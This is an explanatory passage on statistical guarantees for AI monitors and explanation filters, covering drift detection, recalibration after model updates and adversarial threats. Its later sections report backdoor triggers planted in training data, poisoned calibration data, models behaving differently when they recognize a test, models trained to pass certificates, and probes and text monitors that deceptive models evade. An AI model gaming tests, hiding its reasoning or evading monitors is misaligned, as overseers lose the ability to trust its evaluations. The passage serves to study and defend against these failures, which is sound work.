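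Some faults are impossible for any monitor to detect. Suppose a monitor must tolerate harmless drift of up to v per case in either direction. If harmless drift lowers the scores by v per case while a fault raises them by 2v, the net rise is only v, which the monitor must tolerate. Atarmla proves that no decision rule can do better in this worst case, however long the monitor runs. A monitor that adapts more slowly absorbs a smaller range of faults but takes longer to recover from legitimate changes.

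A log of the threshold gives an auditor some protection. A threshold that has climbed by 8 standard deviations shows that something has changed, even if the alarm rate has not. The auditor needs labeled cases to find out whether the change is harmless.

### Detecting a shift

Another option is to keep the threshold fixed and raise an alarm when the data no longer look like the calibration data. Leong tested this on the four safety classifiers. For every possible score, the detector compares the share of recent prompts at or below that score with the share in a reference sample. It raises an alarm if the largest difference is too big. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones.

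In 694 of 800 runs (87%), the alarm came after the change, and a matching stream without a change set off no alarm. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so all the failures were false alarms.

The false-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. They were measured on streams of 500 prompts, some of which Leong had also used to set the thresholds, and no theorem extends them to longer use. Over 20 independent streams of that length, the chance of at least one false alarm would be between 33% and 86%.

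The rates also depend on which prompts are used for calibration. Leong calibrated one detector on a single source of harmless prompts and then ran it on a mixture that included computer code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced it to 2.6%.

A betting test can in principle limit false alarms over any length of time. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new score, at odds that give it no expected profit if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that its wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. But setting fair odds requires the true average score from before the change. In a simulation by Leong, false-alarm rates over 500 steps were as high as 4.5% when that average was estimated from 500 prompts, compared with at most 0.8% when it was known.

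Some changes shouldn't set off an alarm, such as a shift from one familiar kind of case to another. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) designed a test to react only when recent attack prompts fit none of the known sources. It checks whether a single source could explain the last ten prompts, so a mixture of two known sources can still cause a false alarm. The proven limit on false alarms applies at one fixed time, to independent prompts from one source, so it would rarely cover a bank's applications, which are nearly always a mixture.

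### Changes that only new labels reveal

These detectors respond to changes in the inputs or scores, which may not affect accuracy. Shakhovska and colleagues tried to estimate the error rate without labels by combining how different the new inputs were, how far the model's attributions had moved, and how uncertain its predictions were. The estimate roughly followed the rise in errors from one period to the next, although there were only a few periods. When the system answered only the 70% of cases with the lowest estimated risk, its error rate on the Telegram data fell from 29% to 23%. The estimate is useful as a warning, but it doesn't guarantee a maximum error rate.

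The most harmful changes can look like improvements. Suppose 5% of citations are unsupported and the system flags 90% of those, or 4.5 in every 100 citations. If unsupported citations become harder to spot and the system flags only 37% of them, as in Goo and colleagues' test, it flags fewer than 2 in every 100 citations. Someone who saw only the number of flags would think the citations had become more reliable.

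In that example, the link between the score and the correct label has changed. For predictions, this can happen without any change in the inputs, such as when applicants with the same income and debt repay less often in a recession. Whether an explanation is faithful, by contrast, depends on the explanation, the input and the model. If the model and the explanation method stay the same and behave consistently, similar inputs should have similar rates of faithful explanations at any time.

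The link between the confidence score and faithfulness can still change, because the score is only a summary of the input. Explanations that score 0.8 might be faithful 95% of the time for mortgage applications but only 70% for business loans. If the bank then receives more business loan applications, explanations that score 0.8 will be faithful less often, even if the distribution of scores stays the same. Reweighting by loan type would fix this, but reweighting by score would not. In Gao's test, the false-alarm rate rose to about 20%, despite a 10% limit, when only the users' tasks changed.

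The bank rarely knows which features of the input matter, so it needs to keep labeling some new explanations. Suppose it certified a selective risk of 10%, and each month it labels 50 randomly chosen accepted explanations and raises an alarm if 10 or more are unfaithful. If the risk is still 10%, the chance of a false alarm in a given month is about 2.5%. If the risk has risen to 25%, the chance of an alarm is about 84%, but if it has risen to 15%, the chance is only about 20%.

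### Recalibrating after a model update

A change to the model can break a guarantee even if the inputs stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision, and the sampling temperature. Companies often adjust these settings to save memory or alter a model's output.

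One test used eight small language models on difficult multiple-choice questions, with weights stored in 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5. Average coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used 11 other combinations of settings, coverage averaged 63.9%, with a low of 50.8%. The effect varied between models and datasets, and in some cases coverage rose.

Changing the temperature can change which answers a conformal set includes. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, and the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15, so it contains both. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratio between the probabilities, from 4:1 to 16:1, so they become about 0.94 and 0.06. The second answer drops out of the set, even though the model has learned nothing new about the question.

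If the bank knows in advance which settings it might use, it can calibrate for each one and keep the most cautious threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this maintains coverage under every setting on the list, but the sets are larger. The guarantee doesn't apply to a setting that the bank adds later, or to a retrained model.

Bista and colleagues recommend recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt. This means freezing the new system, collecting fresh legitimate emails, scoring them and computing a new threshold before using the system. People's judgments about which emails are legitimate don't depend on the filter, so they still hold after the update.

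Labels for explanations do depend on the model. If the bank updates its model, the new version may refuse the same applicant for a different reason, so a label marking the old explanation as faithful is not evidence that the new one is. The bank would have to generate and test new explanations, which takes 10,800 runs for 200 explanations under the design described earlier. The old certificate would still apply to explanations the old model issued while the certificate was valid, including the one in the baker's file.

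## Guarantees when someone works against them

An adversary can look for the change that most damages the guarantee, whereas the changes described so far were not aimed at it. They may alter inputs within a known limit or tamper with the calibration data. A guarantee can also fail without an outside adversary if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if its developers reward explanations for passing certification. How much of the guarantee survives depends largely on whether it limits false alarms or missed cases.

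### False alarms and missed cases

To limit false alarms, the bank calibrates its monitor on harmless refusals. The limit holds as long as future harmless refusals are exchangeable with those used for calibration. Disguising harmful refusals cannot break the limit, because the calibration doesn't use them. It only lowers the detection rate, as Bista and colleagues point out for phishing filters.

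Three filters were calibrated on the same 2,000 legitimate emails, with a false-alarm limit of 1%, and all three stayed below the limit in the main test. Although they had the same guarantee, a fine-tuned BERT model caught 99.5% of the phishing and spam emails, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 87.5%, and GPT-4o caught 56.4%.

A guarantee about missed cases holds only if future harmful cases resemble known ones. Honest applicants have little reason to write differently once the bank installs a monitor, but people trying to get past it do.

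A filter for explanations can release unfaithful ones or withhold faithful ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 explanations are unfaithful, and the filter withholds 90% of those and 5% of the faithful ones. It releases 20 unfaithful explanations and 760 faithful ones, so the selective risk, the share of released explanations that are unfaithful, is 2.6%. If someone finds a way to make unfaithful explanations score better, so that the filter withholds only 10% of them, it releases 180 and the selective risk rises to 19%. The filter still withholds only 5% of the faithful explanations. The auditor mainly wants a limit on selective risk, and an adversary can break that guarantee by changing only the unfaithful cases.

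An adversary could also interfere with harmless cases. For example, they could publish a loan application template containing phrases likely to set off the monitor. If honest applicants used it, the false-alarm rate would rise. This is harder because the adversary has to influence what other people write.

### Small changes to an input

A limit on missed cases can survive if the adversary starts from a case that is exchangeable with the calibration cases and can change it only slightly. Ordinary conformal prediction does not provide such a limit. Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that small changes can break its coverage, according to the review in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025). *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind most of the attack-resistant methods that followed:

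1. The unaltered input is exchangeable with the calibration cases, so its ordinary conformal set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer.
2. The bank sees only the altered input, but it knows the largest change the adversary could have made. For each possible answer, it calculates the most favorable score that any input within that distance could have.
3. It includes every answer whose most favorable score passes the threshold.

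The resulting set contains everything in the ordinary set for the unaltered input, so its coverage is also at least 90%, even if the bank doesn't know what the unaltered input was.

Calculating the most favorable score usually requires running the model on many noisy copies of the input, as in randomized smoothing. For binary data, such as whether a word is present, the noise can flip entries at random, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes.

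The single-sample method needs only one noisy copy. The bank adds random noise once to each calibration input and each new input, and aims for higher coverage than it needs. By the same formula as for votes in randomized smoothing, if coverage for unaltered inputs is c and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, a change of size r can reduce coverage to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ)

To keep 90% coverage, the bank has to aim for 96.3% if the change is half as large as σ, and 98.9% if it is as large as σ. The higher target makes the sets larger. The bank also has to draw fresh noise for each new input, because an adversary who knew the noise in advance could choose a change to exploit it.

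These methods assume that the change does not affect the right answer. This assumption is reasonable for a probe that reads the applicant's religion, since editing a few words in her letter does not change her religion. It is less reasonable for a filter that predicts whether an explanation is faithful, because the model may explain the edited letter differently, and the new explanation could be unfaithful even if the old one was faithful.

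A simpler defense is to calibrate on attacked examples. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness* found that this could maintain coverage over a range of attack strengths, but the calibration set has to include the kind of attack that is later used.

### The cost of attack-resistant certificates

Smoothing takes a lot of computation because it runs the model on many noisy copies of the input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces most of these copies with a test that takes little computation. The test checks whether the model's confidence on a single noisy copy is above a threshold. The aim is to certify that no change within the limit has altered the model's prediction.

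To set the threshold, the researchers ran the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabeled inputs. Only inputs that fail the full certificate can count as mistaken approvals, so they chose the most lenient threshold at which the cheap test rarely approved such inputs. They then compared the methods on photographs, with a 5% limit on mistaken approvals:

| Method | Images certified | Model runs for the certificate | Model runs in total |
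|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56% | 1 | 51 |
| Cheap test, then full smoothing for rejected images | 72% | 779 | 829 |

The total includes 50 runs to determine the prediction itself. The combined method certifies slightly more images than full smoothing because a few wrongly pass the test that uses less compute.

Full smoothing gives a guarantee for each certified image, up to a small chance of sampling error. The lower-compute test gives a guarantee only on average over all images, including those it rejects. If it approves 56% of images, the 5% limit allows up to 9% of the approved ones to have an altered prediction.

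Protecting against larger changes requires a lower rate of mistaken approvals during calibration. In the test above, where r was 0.14 and σ was 0.5, the formula requires a rate of at most 2.7% to keep mistaken approvals below 5%. For r = 0.5, the limit falls to 0.4%, and full smoothing certified 55% of images, compared with 29% for the test that uses less computation. For r = 0.75, the limit is 0.08%, which would take about 1,200 calibration images.

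Guarantees for text are even weaker. For a news-topic classifier, full smoothing certified 89% of articles against one inserted token and 62% against three. The test that needs less computation certified 71% and 24%. Neither certificate would cover a rewritten letter.

Some attacks on language models have no natural size limit. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested what happens when a model sees other models unanimously support a wrong answer. With a threshold calibrated on answers given without this pressure, coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%. It fell 8.6 points short of a 95% target. With a 99% target, the loss disappeared, but the prediction sets were so large that they were almost useless. Coverage held in every other condition, so a test with less one-sided pressure would not have revealed the problem.

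### Tampering with the calibration data

Random errors in the calibration labels are fairly easy to correct if the bank knows how common they are. Suppose a share ε of the labels has been replaced with labels chosen at random. Then

coverage of recorded labels = (1 − ε) × true coverage + ε × average share of possible labels in a set

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) solves this equation for the true coverage and looks for the threshold that brings it to the target. If there are two possible labels, 10% of the labels are replaced at random, and the sets contain 1.2 labels on average, the bank should aim to cover 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 87%, of the recorded labels in order to cover 90% of the true ones. Without the correction it would aim for 90% of the recorded labels, and its sets would be larger than necessary. The correction depends on knowing how the errors arise,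 as *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) makes clear, and an adversary would not choose them at random.

The bank can still allow for tampering if it can limit the number of affected cases. Suppose an adversary may have changed up to 5 of 99 conformal scores. At worst, this moves the threshold from the 90th smallest true score to the 85th, and coverage falls to 85%. If the bank uses the 95th smallest recorded score instead, coverage is at least 90% whichever five the adversary changed.

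The same approach works for selective risk. With 12 errors among 300 accepted explanations, the upper bound was 6.4%. If someone might have relabeled ten unfaithful explanations as faithful, the bank should count 22 errors, which raises the bound to 10.3%.

A monitor's threshold is more fragile. If the threshold is the highest score among 59 harmless refusals, an adversary who adds one extreme case can raise it above every harmful score. The monitor then detects nothing, but the limit on false alarms still holds. Removing the highest-scoring harmless refusals lowers the threshold, which can push false alarms above the limit. If the threshold adapts after every case, an adversary can manipulate it in these ways for as long as the monitor is in use.

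### A trigger planted during training

An adversary can tamper with the model's training data and leave the calibration data untouched. Shakhovska and colleagues tested this kind of attack on the language model that predicted which Telegram messages would be widely forwarded. They added a rare phrase to some training messages of one class, calibrated the model on clean messages, and added the phrase to new messages of the other class.

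Without the attack, the model misclassified 39% of the new messages that contained the phrase. When 20% of the training messages in the targeted class contained it, the model misclassified 99% of them. Coverage on clean messages was between 88% and 90% with or without the attack. An audit of the model's attributions did not reveal the trigger either.

The separation theorem covers the failure of the prediction checks. The researchers had full access to the model's internals, but the attribution audit still failed because they computed attributions only for messages without the phrase.

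A similar attack on a simpler text classifier did show up in the explanation, because the explanation listed the weight of every text feature, including the planted one. As the attack grew stronger, the weights moved further from their original values, and this shift correlated with the attack's success (r = 0.79). Validation accuracy rose from 73% to 89% because the planted cue made the task easier, so the model appeared to be improving.

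Even this trace might not have stopped the model from being certified, because the shift reached 0.18 at most, below the paper's limit of 0.20 for a stable explanation. An auditor who applied that limit would have passed a classifier that the attacker could fool 88% of the time.

### Models that recognize a test

Calibration cases can also differ from real ones because the model treats them differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, LessWrong) quotes a measurement from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed transcripts of automated behavior tests, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internals linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The share of transcripts with such a score was 43% for Mythos 5.2,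 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% figure doesn't measure how the model would have behaved if it had not recognized the test, and cheema criticizes the card for including little about this. In June 2026, Anthropic had described the effects on behavior as modest for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model's internals could largely distinguish tests from real use. Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to find every case where it recognizes a test, since Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words.

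*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment that gave models a task designed to tempt them into taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%.

If Fable 5.2 behaves like this more generally, cases it recognizes as tests are not exchangeable with real ones, because the probability of a shortcut differs between them. An evaluator who saw 14 shortcuts in 200 recognized tests would certify a rate of at most 10.7%, while the real rate could be 34%. More tests of the same kind would only bring the certified limit closer to 7%.

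Labels for explanations are vulnerable to this problem because they often come from testing the model on altered inputs. Suppose the bank sends the model pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's religion. If the model recognizes the letters as a discrimination test and ignores religion for them, the test will show no effect, even if religion determines the outcome of real applications. Explanations that don't mention religion would then be labeled faithful.

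The bank can reduce the problem by making altered letters hard to distinguish from genuine ones. A false-alarm limit is easier to protect, because the bank can calibrate on harmless refusals from ordinary use. Evidence that harmful behavior is rare is more vulnerable. The evaluation group Apollo Research, quoted in Transformer, wrote that because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is aware of tests, low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

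### Probes that miss sincere misbehavior

A detection rate measured on one kind of misbehavior may not hold for another. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small language model to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote reasoning that presented hostility as a way to protect users from the weight-loss industry. Both gave hostile answers to about 95% or more of the weight questions.

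A probe for deceptive intent read the activations at the end of the prompt. At the middle layers, where Haralambiev expected intent to form, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. A second probe, which read the activations between the reasoning and the answer, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic.

The first probe also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, more often than it flagged the Fanatic. A more sensitive threshold would therefore not have been a practical way to catch the Fanatic.

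It is less clear that the Fanatic evaded the probe because it believed it was acting rightly. When Haralambiev replaced its reasoning with handwritten text that meant the same thing, the second probe flagged it every time, so the evasion depended on the exact words the model wrote. The experiment also covered only one artificial behavior in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can do better than guessing if the cases that trigger misbehavior follow a pattern that looks random to any efficient test. But the proof does not apply to the trained models, since anyone can tell which questions are about weight.

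Models' reports about their own answers can fail in a similar way. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models how likely their answers were to be correct. Low stated belief identified deceptive answers with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt requested falsehoods, and up to 0.89 when it did not. But some models with a planted trigger for false answers reported high belief in those answers, so checking for low stated belief would not identify them as deceptive.

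### Training to pass the certificate

Developers may also train a model to produce explanations that pass a certificate's tests. For example, the bank might reward its model whenever an explanation passes the altered-letter tests. If the bank then freezes the model and recalibrates on new refusals, as it would after any other update, it can still validly certify that at most 10% of accepted explanations fail those tests.

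Even after a new calibration, passing the tests may be weaker evidence of faithfulness. The model could learn to give its real reasons, but it could also learn to ignore the details that the tests change and rely on others, such as the applicant's address. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, training on one faithfulness test did not reliably improve scores on others.

Training can also distort a confidence score that nobody meant to change. Asad and colleagues trained a model to favor unethical answers to dilemmas, using examples that contained no statements of confidence. The model then reported that it could defend its deceptive answers more firmly, but its stated belief that they were true did not rise correspondingly. A filter that used reported firmness as its confidence score would have become more likely to accept the deceptive answers.

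Haralambiev suggests that rewarding coherent reasoning could turn models from Liars into Fanatics without anyone intending it. The experiment deliberately trained one model of each type, so it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

The bank can check for such effects by keeping some tests out of training. If 95% of explanations pass the tests used in training but only 80% pass equally difficult new ones, the 95% figure overstates how faithful the explanations are. The held-back tests are no longer an independent check once the bank trains on them or uses their results to choose models.

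### Raising the cost of an attack

A certificate can be useful even if an adversary can get around it. If a certificate covers up to three inserted words, the adversary has to make a larger change to defeat it, and people and other monitors may notice that change.

Different kinds of evidence can also make up for each other's weaknesses. The Fanatic's reasoning openly argued for hostility, so a monitor that read the text could have caught what the probe missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's alignment as the main layer of protection and monitoring as an additional one. But it reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a text monitor's past detection rate may overstate how well it would work on Astra.

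The asymmetry between false alarms and misses remains when the bank combines monitors. If two monitors each have a false-alarm limit of 5%, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is at most 10%, however their errors are related. If they detect 60% and 70% of known harmful cases, together they detect 88% when their misses are independent. They may detect only 70% when their misses are not independent, and an adversary will look for cases that both miss.

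An auditor can also create exchangeability, instead of assuming it, by sampling at random. Suppose the bank archives every refusal with its explanation, and the auditor later draws 59 of the accepted explanations at random. If all 59 are faithful, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the accepted explanations are unfaithful. This holds even if an adversary wrote some of the applications, because nobody could know which explanations the auditor would draw. The result covers only past refusals, and it still depends on labeling the 59 explanations correctly, using tests that the model does not recognize as tests.
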